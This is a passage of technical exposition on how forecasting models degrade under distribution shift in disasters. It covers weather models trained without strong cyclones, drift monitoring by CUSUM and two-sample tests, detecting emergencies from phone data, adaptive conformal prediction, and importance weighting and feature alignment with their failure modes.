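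STaBERT lost the largest share of its score but still had the highest GEO-BLEU in the emergency. Emergency planners need a model with low error during the disaster. The size of the drop is a poor basis for choosing one, because a model that is equally bad in all conditions shows no drop.

### A weather model without strong cyclones

To isolate the accuracy a model loses because its training data differ from the test conditions, researchers need to keep the test the same and change only the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour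 steps.

The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The stronger a tropical cyclone (such as a hurricane or typhoon), the lower its central pressure. The team deleted every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm on the five-step hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data.

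A control version of the training data left out the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong storms. Two more versions left out strong storms in only one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The team trained five models on each version and five on the full data, using different random starting points. It then tested all 25 models on the 20 Category 5 storms in the ERA5 data from 2018 to 2023.

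For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control models reached pressures below 970 hPa, the researchers' threshold for Category 5, although about a day late. The models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would at first weaken and then strengthen slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. The same failure appeared across all 20 storms. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data. The control models did about as well as the full ones, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

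This is an extreme form of covariate shift. The atmosphere follows the same laws in a Category 5 storm as in a weaker one, but the models were trained without tropical examples of that intensity. Training on low-pressure storms from outside the tropics did not help. Sun and colleagues explain that those storms draw their energy from different processes, so their wind and pressure are related differently.

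Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean helped much more. Models trained without the Western Pacific's strong storms still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms tested in that basin, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. Models trained without the North Atlantic's strong storms also did far better than models trained without any strong storms. Both sets still did worse overall than the models trained on all the data, possibly because they had fewer intense storms to learn from.

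Models trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A developer who checked only these standard scores would have had no reason to suspect that the models would predict a moderate hurricane in place of a devastating one.

### Why operational hurricane forecasts do well

By 2026, AI models were among the best tools for forecasting hurricanes. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports results for WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It also predicted wind speeds more accurately than a specialised US hurricane model. It has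 run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it in preparing their official forecasts.

These results do not contradict the experiment, because the DeepMind model had the data that Sun and colleagues withheld. It learned from decades of global weather and from a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their measured wind speeds. For each test year, the team retrained it on data through the end of the previous year. Most of the test storms therefore had strong precedents in the training data. Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning is bad at extremes. Their evidence supports this for rare events with precedents, but average errors over three seasons give little evidence of how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in the database.

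Track forecasts are also an easier case because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, even when the storm is. In the withheld-storm experiment, the models kept their skill at predicting tracks and lost it only for intensity.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that models in current use also forecast a storm's position better than its strength. They tested FGN, a Google model trained on gridded weather data without the cyclone database. FGN gave better probability forecasts of storm position than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. Its developers had fine-tuned it on analyses with stronger winds, yet its storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5, its original training data, which is known to make cyclones too weak. This suggests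 that the original data still influence the forecasts, although Chalumeau and colleagues note that it does not prove it. Adding measured wind speeds to training, as the DeepMind team did, directly addresses the weak winds in the training data.

### What makes a loss large or small

Models tend to lose more accuracy the further a disaster lies outside their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke a location's record for the month. Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models they tested had smaller errors than the European Centre's physics-based model. On record-breaking events, the AI models had larger errors at almost all lead times, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.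 These models produced only single forecasts, so newer models that predict a range of outcomes might do better.

A model can predict a local record if it has learned from similar events elsewhere. In April 2024 a storm brought about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the maximum in the training data was 33 millimetres. GraphCast, another Google model, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. To find out how, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, trained it further on altered data in which similar storms elsewhere never produced more than 30 millimetres. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 millimetres, although the predicted winds and pressure patterns remained good. The original forecast had evidently depended on heavier storms in other regions.

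Borrowing examples from other places is less reliable than the Dubai case suggests. Many of the records that Zhang and colleagues studied must also have had more extreme counterparts elsewhere, since a record temperature in Siberia may be ordinary in a desert, yet the AI models still underestimated them. The cyclone experiment suggests this is because a similar value of one variable is not enough, and examples from elsewhere help when the same process produced them. This condition is harder to meet when predicting mobility, because people in two cities may respond differently to the same amount of rain.

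The loss also depends on how much a model relies on relationships that the disaster changes. STaBERT gained the most from information about places and weekly routines, and it lost most of that gain in the emergency. Models of cyclone tracks rely on relationships that change little, because the winds that determine the tracks behave much as usual.

Percentage losses are hard to compare across tasks because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, whereas an error measured in vehicles has no upper limit. Comparing the 47 per cent fall in DeepMove's accuracy with the roughly sixfold rise in a traffic model's error during Hurricane Irma therefore does not show which model failed more badly.

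## Detecting that conditions have changed

After a disaster, a forecasting model keeps producing numbers in the usual format even when they are badly wrong, so operators need a separate way to detect the problem. They can track the model's errors or, without waiting for outcomes, compare its recent inputs with earlier ones. They can also use phone network data to detect emergencies independently of any forecasting model, because emergencies often change how many people are in an area and how much they call.

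### Monitoring forecast errors

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up errors over time, so a run of moderately bad forecasts can raise an alarm even if no single error is remarkable. Each hour, the operator subtracts the actual flow from the forecast and standardises the result, using the mean and standard deviation of such errors on normal days. The standardised error zₜ averages 0 in normal conditions and equals 3 when the forecast is three standard deviations too high. The chart keeps a running sum:

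Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each hour stops small fluctuations from adding up, and the floor at zero prevents a long run of low forecasts from delaying a later alarm.

Suppose the sum is zero when a disaster strikes, and every later forecast is exactly three standard deviations too high. The sum is 2.5 after one hour and 5 after two, which is not above the threshold. After three hours it reaches 7.5 and triggers the alarm.

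Real errors vary from hour to hour, so the alarm may come earlier or later. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes the average number of observations before an alarm. The standard calculation assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| Steady shift in the errors | Average hours to an alarm above 5 | Average hours to an alarm above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 930.89 | 2,553.11 |
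| 0.5 standard deviations | 38.01 | 51.34 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10.38 | 12.37 |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.01 | 4.68 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.57 | 2.98 |

One false alarm every 931 hours, or about 39 days, is tolerable for a single area, but an operator who monitors 1,000 areas hourly should expect about 26 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces this to about nine a day and delays detection of a three-standard-deviation shift by less than half an hour on average.

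This chart reacts only to forecasts that are too high. Detecting forecasts that are too low, for example when evacuees fill a motorway, requires a mirror-image chart, which *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) defines with a sum that runs downward from zero. Running both charts with a threshold of 5 halves the average time between false alarms to 465 hours, so 1,000 areas would produce about 52 false alarms a day. Real forecast errors also tend to persist. An unusually warm Sunday, for example, can push errors in the same direction for hours across a whole city. False alarms will therefore probably be more frequent than in the table and come in bunches.

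Error monitoring can't detect a change until outcomes are known. A forecast for an hour ahead can be checked within the hour, but Lyu and colleagues' recovery model forecasts seven days, so the error for the last day is unknown until a week later. A chart of signed errors can also miss a disaster that makes some forecasts far too high and others far too low, because the errors cancel. An operator can guard against this by charting squared errors too.

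A chart showing low errors doesn't always mean that normal life has resumed. In the earlier example of a two-week disruption, the errors fell to zero in the second week while the city's traffic was still at a fifth of its normal level.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Here it compares recent inputs with reference inputs from normal times.

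Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel κ, a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The test averages this score over pairs of inputs:

MMD² = mean κ(old, old) + mean κ(new, new) − 2 × mean κ(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old input is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the total is close to zero. To find out how large a total could arise by chance, the operator shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times, recalculating the total each time. The operator raises an alarm if the real total is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

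Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new, using half of each set, and test it on the rest. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the operator treats a significantly higher score as a sign that the inputs have changed. For example, a classifier that was only guessing would get 60 or more out of 100 test inputs right less than 3 per cent of the time.

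In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early benchmark of tests for detecting changes in data, using two collections of small images. They altered the images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class, and recorded how often each test detected the change. They also used a simple test to compare each output of an existing image classifier on old and new images.

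| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The tests on the model's outputs did best overall. They detected 82 per cent of large shifts from 100 images, but only 14 per cent of small ones. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, they detected it about half the time, even with 1,000 images. A citywide test could similarly miss a flood confined to a few neighbourhoods.

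The time needed to collect 100 inputs depends on what counts as an input. If each is an hourly snapshot of the whole city, collecting them takes more than four days. If each is one person's recent movements, thousands may arrive within minutes, but they are not independent when the same storm affects everyone. Consecutive hourly snapshots are not independent either, and Rabanser and colleagues left data of this kind to future work. The reference data must also match the time of day and week, or the test will raise false alarms over routine changes, such as those on Monday mornings.

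Input tests cannot detect a change that has not reached the inputs. If an earthquake strikes just before eight on a Monday, the hour, the weekday and the previous hour's flow may all look normal, even though the next hour's flow will be abnormal. The test can detect the change only once the new flow becomes an input to later forecasts. If the inputs never include recent flows, the test may never detect it.

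### Emergencies in phone records

Detectors based on phone data usually compare the activity at each mast with what is normal for that hour and weekday. Bagrow, Wang and Barabási (2011), in *Collective response of human populations to large-scale emergencies*, found that calls jump right after an emergency begins and then decline, whereas they build up more gradually around a concert or festival. The change is local, so counts over too wide an area can't distinguish it from ordinary traffic, while counts over very small areas are too low to be statistically reliable. For this second reason, the detector in *Information spreading during emergencies and anomalous events* (2017) ignores places that average less than one call a minute, which could exclude remote villages.

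Dobra, Williams and Eagle (2015) looked for unusual days in three and a half years of phone records from Rwanda in *Spatiotemporal Detection of Unusual Human Population Behavior Using Mobile Phone Data*. For each five-kilometre cell with a mast, they compared its users' calls and movements on each day with those on other days in the same 60-day period. They then grouped neighbouring cells that were unusual on the same day. When earthquakes struck near Lake Kivu in February 2008, all nine active cells in Rwanda within 50 kilometres of the epicentres had unusually high calls and movement.

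Calls and movement dropped after other emergencies. The day after floods swept away 42 homes in September 2007, both were unusually low in 53 cells. But heavy rain had begun a week earlier and activity was low across the country, so Dobra and colleagues were not sure that the floods alone had caused the drop. Daily totals can also hide a response. In the 2014 preprint of their paper, the researchers note that people may call more in the first hour and less for the rest of the day.

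*Countrywide arrhythmia* (Gundogdu, Incel and colleagues, 2016) gives hit and false-alarm figures for detecting emergencies from hourly call counts in Ivory Coast from late 2011 to early 2012. In its model, the number of calls at each mast is the normal number for that hour and weekday, plus extra calls during an event. The model estimates the probability of an event in each hour, and the researchers counted an emergency as detected if the average probability at nearby masts passed a threshold.

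The method detected 15 of 19 emergencies, while a simpler comparison with average call volume detected eight. In a separate test with a different list of events, it detected 92 per cent of the events, but only 32 per cent of its alarms matched one. An earlier method, which Dong and colleagues (2015) described in *Inferring Unusual Crowd Events From Mobile Phone Call Detail Records*, looked for people moving together in unusual ways. It also detected 92 per cent of events, but only 7 per cent of its alarms matched one. Some of the unmatched alarms may have been for real events that no one reported.

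Linking detections to events is also uncertain. After an attack on 3 February near the city of Bouaké, the detector found nothing until the next day, which was also a religious holiday and the day the national football team played in the Africa Cup. Football matches regularly produced a surge of calls across the country.

The emergencies in Ivory Coast were mostly political violence and protests, and the detector flagged only increases in calls. Gundogdu and colleagues deleted the records from a period when half the country was short of power, but gaps in the remaining data from some masts still caused false alarms. A natural disaster would be a harder test, because power cuts and missing data are likely just when the detector is needed.

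Later work in Paris cut the detection time to minutes. Lemaire, Furno and colleagues (2024), in *Early detection of critical urban events using mobile phone network data*, counted calls and text messages per minute at each antenna over three months in 2019. One detector compares each count with the median for the same minute of the week. The other forecasts the count and raises an alarm if the error is more than three standard deviations above its recent average. They set three alarm levels, which in normal conditions each antenna should reach about once every four hours, once a day and once a week.

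| Intended alarm frequency | Events detected, weekly median | Correct alarm minutes, weekly median | Events detected, forecast errors | Correct alarm minutes, forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 hours | 80% | 2.4% | 66% | 1.0% |
| Daily | 44% | 9.3% | 55% | 3.2% |
| Weekly | 36% | 28.6% | 27% | 7.0% |

At the strictest level, 71 per cent of the weekly-median detector's alarm minutes fell outside any listed event. The detector still did far better than chance, since random alarms would have been correct only 0.23 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent detection rate at the loosest level is weaker evidence, because a single alarm during an event counted as a success. The study gives an alarm frequency of 0.15 per cent of minutes for this level, and random alarms at that frequency would detect a three-hour concert near four antennas about two times in three.

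Most of the 86 events in the study by Lemaire and colleagues were concerts, sports fixtures and cultural gatherings. Only three were fires, including the one at Notre-Dame cathedral. They report that their methods missed some local incidents with few witnesses, such as fires and car accidents.

Smoke became visible from outside Notre-Dame at 18:52, and within five minutes the antenna nearest the cathedral reached a persistent high alarm. But the cathedral's fire alarm had started at 18:20 and staff had called the fire brigade at 18:51, so the phone data gave the emergency services no earlier warning. The data could still have helped to show how far the public reaction had spread. Detectors that rely on text messages may also become less useful as people switch to messaging apps. *Detection of anomalous spatio-temporal patterns of app traffic* (Medina, Babul and colleagues, 2024) instead used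 the volume of app data to study reactions to the same fire and to a bombing in Lyon.

### What an alarm leaves open

A test for changes in a model's inputs can raise an alarm even when the model's accuracy has not fallen. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest finding the correct answers for the inputs that look most clearly new and checking the model's accuracy on those. For hourly traffic forecasts, the counters provide the correct answers automatically if they are working.

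Combining input tests with error monitoring narrows down the cause, but often leaves several possibilities.

| Inputs | Errors | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Normal | Covariate shift that the model handles well |
| Normal | Larger | Concept shift, or faulty measurement of the outcomes |
| Changed | Larger | Inputs with few precedents in training, concept shift, faulty sensors, or conditions that any model would find harder to predict |

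The right response depends on which kind of change has occurred. Giving more weight to the rare past cases that resemble the new inputs can help under covariate shift, but not if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the sensors have failed, updating the model on their readings would make it wrongly predict that people are gone.

Dobra and colleagues' method found unusually few calls and little movement in 61 cells on 24 April 2008, and in 53 the next day. The researchers could not identify an event that explained the drop. People staying at home or a network fault could have caused it. Operators can look for the cause in records of which masts were working, or in a source that does not depend on the phone network, such as road detectors.

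### Widening the intervals after misses

A forecaster can also respond to errors by widening the range around each forecast. For a 90 per cent interval, conformal prediction finds the size that 90 per cent of recent errors did not exceed and extends the interval by that amount on either side of the forecast. If that size is 150 trips, a forecast of 1,000 becomes an interval from 850 to 1,150. The method assumes that the next error is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A disaster breaks this assumption because the large errors all come after it begins.

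Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, adjusts the interval after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The current setting αₜ determines which percentile of past errors sets the interval's width, such as the 90th at 0.1 or the 95th at 0.05. The step size γ controls how fast αₜ adjusts, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. With α at 0.1 and this step size, each success raises αₜ by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so a single miss moves the interval only from the 90th percentile to the 90.45th.

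If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide. The next outcome cannot miss, so αₜ starts to rise again. This keeps αₜ within narrow limits and leads to a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data. Over T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With α₁ = 0.1, this limit is 181/T after T hours. After 24 hours it is about 7.5, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. It starts to constrain the number of misses only after 201 hours, more than eight days into the disaster. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 hours, or about two years.

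The same argument gives a tighter limit on misses alone, 0.1T + 21, but this still allows all of the first 23 intervals to miss. This can happen if, for example, a disaster makes every forecast 500 trips too high, no earlier error was that large, and the operator keeps using only the earlier errors. The intervals then miss for 23 hours, until αₜ drops below zero. After that, about nine in ten intervals are infinitely wide and the rest miss. The long-run miss rate is exactly the 10% target, but none of the intervals is useful to a rescue planner.

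Adding each new error to the record lets the intervals reflect the size of the disaster errors. With a rolling record of 720 hours, the misses in this example would end after 17 hours. A larger step size also speeds up the response. At γ = 0.05, three misses are enough to make the interval infinite, but on ordinary days the width would vary much more from hour to hour.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. Over a year of hourly forecasts, 23 misses in a row add only about 0.26 percentage points to the miss rate. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on share-price volatility, their method kept coverage close to 90 per cent through the 2008 financial crisis, but they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, which would hide misses on a few consecutive days.

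## Reweighting and aligning data from normal times

As a storm approaches, an operator may know many of the inputs for the coming hours, such as the forecast rainfall, but not how many people will travel. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses inputs from the target (here, the storm), without any target outcomes, to adjust a model trained on the source (here, normal times). Some methods give more weight to source cases that resemble the target, while others transform the inputs to make the source and target data more similar.

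### Importance weighting

The goal is a low average error in the target, but all the cases with known outcomes come from the source. Let L(x, y) be a model's error on one case. Its average in the target, summed over all inputs and outcomes, is

Σ p_target(x) P_target(y|x) L(x, y)

If the relation P(y|x) is the same in both settings, P_source(y|x) can replace P_target(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) then gives

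Σ p_source(x) P_source(y|x) × [p_target(x)/p_source(x)] × L(x, y)

This is an average over the source in which each error counts in proportion to the weight

w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x)

A developer can therefore train a model for the target by minimising the weighted error on source cases. This method is called importance weighting, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces it to Shimodaira's work in 2000.

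The derivation assumes that P(y|x) does not change and that the source contains every kind of input that occurs in the target. If the source lacks some of those inputs, their weights have a zero in the denominator.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 normal hours had heavy rain, and heavy rain is forecast for 90 per cent of the hours ahead. Each hour with heavy rain gets a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90, and every other hour gets 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. If none of the 1,000 hours had heavy rain, the weight would be 0.9/0, which is undefined. The weather models trained without strong tropical cyclones had this problem, and reweighting weaker storms would not have supplied the missing examples.

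Developers rarely know the two distributions, so they estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in the tests for detecting shifts. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, the weight is c/(1 − c), where c is the estimated probability that an input comes from the target. For a rainy hour in the example, the correct c is about 0.989, which gives a weight of 90. An estimate of 0.98 would give 49, and 0.995 would give 199, so a small error in c can roughly halve or double the weight.

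### Effective sample size

Large weights make training depend on a few cases. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision. *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026) defines it as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. An equivalent formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example this is 1,000²/81,010, or about 12. If errors vary equally in wet and dry hours, the random error in the weighted average is nine times as large as with 1,000 equally weighted hours. Each rainy hour has 9 per cent of the total weight, so a single football final on a wet evening could noticeably distort the model.

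Adding inputs usually makes this worse. When inputs vary independently, their weights multiply, so five inputs that would each halve the effective sample size together reduce 1,000 hours to about 31. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting. But leaving out an input that matters, such as whether a bridge is open, can break the condition that P(y|x) stays the same.

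Developers can also make the weights less extreme by capping them or raising them to a power below 1. Taking square roots in the example increases the effective sample size from 12 to about 168, but reduces the rainy hours' share of the total weight from 90 to 23 per cent. This makes the training data less noisy but also less like the target. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best compromise depends on things the developer does not know, including how severe the shift is and how well the model can fit the true relation.

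### When the weights make little difference

Suppose people make 1,000 trips in a dry hour and 400 in a rainy one, and rain falls in 1% of the training hours but 90% of the target hours. A model that predicts a single number for every hour will predict 994 without weights and 460, the correct average for the target, with them. A model with rain among its inputs will predict 1,000 for dry hours and 400 for rainy ones with or without weights, so weighting doesn't improve its predictions.

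Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a simulated covariate shift in *SKADA-Bench*. Reweighting significantly improved accuracy with a linear classifier, but with a flexible one, seven reweighting methods had accuracies between 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.88 for no adaptation. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) largely reproduced the results of an earlier study, which found that importance weights affect neural networks mainly early in training. Most recent mobility models are neural networks, so reweighting may improve them only slightly even when its two conditions hold.

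### When the weights do harm

Under concept shift, reweighting can turn a good model into a bad one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) constructed two cases with the same source data and target inputs, where reweighting improves the model in one case and worsens it in the other.

Suppose a model predicts whether a road is busy or quiet from rainfall x, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally common in the normal data. The road is quiet when x is between 0.7 and 0.9 and busy otherwise, perhaps because drivers divert to it from flooded roads in the heaviest rain. The model can use only one cutoff, predicting "busy" below it and "quiet" above it. The best cutoff for the normal data is 0.7, which gives wrong predictions only when x is above 0.9.

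A disaster then brings rainfall that stays above 0.9. Reweighting puts all the weight on past hours in that range and moves the cutoff to 1, so the model predicts a busy road. If drivers divert as before, this fixes a model that would have been wrong every hour. But if this road floods too, the reweighted model is wrong every hour, while the original would have been right. The operator cannot tell from the available data which case applies.

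Failed equipment can have the same effect. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used importance weighting to estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the outcomes, rather than to train the model. The model predicted which subscribers would leave a music service. They increased the share of less active subscribers in one test and simulated a database fault in another by setting recorded activity to zero for a random half of the subscribers.

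They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs target inputs with source cases and assumes the outcomes have stayed the same. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no loss of accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of subscribers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
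| Recorded activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated the loss of accuracy almost exactly when the population changed, but when the records were faulty it did worse than assuming no loss. It gave more weight to people who really were inactive, and they were more likely to leave than active subscribers with missing data. Phone masts that lose power create the same problem for mobility models, because reweighting would give more weight to past hours when few people travelled, even if the streets were full during the outage.

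### Feature alignment

Feature alignment replaces the inputs x with features g(x), chosen so that their distribution is similar in source and target. The developer then trains a predictor on the source features and applies it to the target features.

Transfer component analysis looks for a few combinations of the inputs that have a small maximum mean discrepancy between source and target, while preserving as much of the inputs' variation as possible. Operators can use the same discrepancy to detect a shift. At least one model for transfer between cities uses transfer component analysis.

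Adversarial training learns the features with a neural network. Ismail Fawaz, Del Grosso and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Time Series Classification*, describe three components. An encoder computes the features, a predictor uses them to estimate the outcome, and a discriminator tries to tell whether they came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to minimise

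prediction loss − λ × discriminator loss

while the discriminator is trained to minimise its own loss. The encoder thus learns features that predict source outcomes but make source and target hard to tell apart. A larger λ puts more emphasis on alignment. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues note that most of the theory and algorithms in this field assume covariate shift.

A simple way to align data is to divide each count by the average for its period. Suppose the recorded inflow to a station is normally 600 or 1,400 people an hour, equally often, and the station is crowded only in the busier hours. After a disaster, the counts fall to 300 and 700. Dividing by the averages, 1,000 before the disaster and 500 after it, gives 0.6 and 1.4 in both periods, so the data align perfectly.

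If half the phones have lost their signal but people are travelling as usual, the aligned model correctly predicts every crowded hour, while a model using the original counts never predicts crowding and is wrong half the time. But if travel has really halved and the station is never crowded, the aligned model is wrong half the time and the model using the original counts is always right. The second case is an example of negative transfer, in which adaptation makes predictions worse.

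### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that motivates much of the work on alignment. For yes-or-no outcomes, and leaving aside a term for sampling error,

target error ≤ source error + divergence + best joint error

The divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules the model could learn, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule can achieve.

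The proof compares the trained rule, h, with the best joint rule, h*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and the divergence gives the bound. For example, if h's source error is 5 per cent, the divergence is 10 per cent and the best joint error (the sum of h*'s source and target errors) is 3 per cent, h's target error is at most 18 per cent.

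Adversarial training is designed to reduce the first two terms. A developer can estimate both without target outcomes, but not the best joint error. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues show that if either the divergence or the best joint error can be large, no method without target outcomes can guarantee success, even when P(y|x) is unchanged. With detailed inputs, the target may contain no hour that exactly matches a past one, so an unchanged P(y|x) is not enough to determine the right prediction.

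### How alignment raises the joint error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave an example in which perfect alignment is harmful. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 when x is above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 when x is below 1.5. The rule "predict 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for all source and target inputs.

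Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns them, so that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the outcome is 1 only for inputs above 0.5 in the source and only for inputs below 0.5 in the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one setting and wrong in the other. The source and target error rates always add up to 1, so a model with no errors in the source is wrong about every case in the target.

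For models that predict 1 within a single interval, alignment reduced the divergence from 1 to 0 but raised the best joint error from 0 to 1. The bound has not improved, and the actual error may have become worse, because without alignment an interval that fitted the source perfectly would have been wrong about at most half of the target. A developer who could see only the source error and the divergence would think the alignment had worked perfectly.

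Alignment also causes errors when outcomes become more or less frequent. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, the model must predict each outcome equally often in both. In the station example, crowding falls from half of all hours to none when travel really halves. A model that predicts crowding half the time is wrong in half of the disaster hours, and one that never predicts it misses every crowded hour in normal times. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the combined error across two settings when outcome frequencies differ between them, as they often do in disasters.

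They also tested adversarial training on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits that differed in how often each digit appeared. Accuracy on the target data rose quickly in the first few training iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source data kept improving. A developer without outcomes from the target would not know when to stop training.

*Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (2026) warns that aligning time series from different regimes can create false matches. For example, an alignment method might match a quiet Monday after an earthquake with a normal Sunday because the counts are similar, even though people are travelling for different reasons. The paper proposes grouping series with compatible structure before aligning them.

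### Tests against no adaptation

Lalou and colleagues used simulated shifts and real data to compare 20 methods with a model trained only on source data. The mapping methods transform the source inputs to match the target data, then train a model on the transformed inputs and their original outcomes. The table shows accuracy in three simulated shifts and on two tabular datasets, one for identifying poisonous mushrooms and one for detecting phishing websites.

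| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Mushrooms | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Reweighting, seven methods | 0.85–0.89 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.51–0.75 | 0.46–0.91 |
| Mapping, six methods | 0.71–0.78 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Transfer component analysis | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
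| Trained on target outcomes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In the simulated concept shift, the best mapping methods did as well as a model trained on target outcomes. This is encouraging only for changes that transforming the inputs can undo, such as equipment that records a constant fraction of trips. Under the other two simulated shifts, all six mapping methods did worse than no adaptation, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Reweighting was safer but rarely helped much. Its lowest scores on the tabular data came from a single method that assumes the inputs are normally distributed.

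Transfer component analysis did about as well as random guessing on both tabular datasets. Poor tuning may be partly responsible. Without target outcomes, Lalou and colleagues had to choose this method's settings using an indirect score that was almost unrelated to actual accuracy. An emergency agency would also have to tune the method without target outcomes.

Alignment also had mixed results on time series. *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (2022) tested its method on 16 source–target pairs, where the average score without adaptation was 0.690. A version that relied on adversarial training alone averaged 0.682 and did worse than no adaptation on 10 pairs. The full method, which also compares altered versions of the same series and matches similar series across settings, averaged 0.723 but still did worse than no adaptation on four.

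Negative transfer also occurs in traffic control, where methods can learn from experience in the target conditions. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) tested traffic signal controllers on real-world changes in demand. A controller that did not adapt outperformed two that did. One of the adaptive controllers performed reasonably well in the morning and midday peaks but poorly in the evening peak, when traffic was most different. These controllers did not use reweighting or alignment, so the result is only indirect evidence about those methods.

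### How common concept shift is

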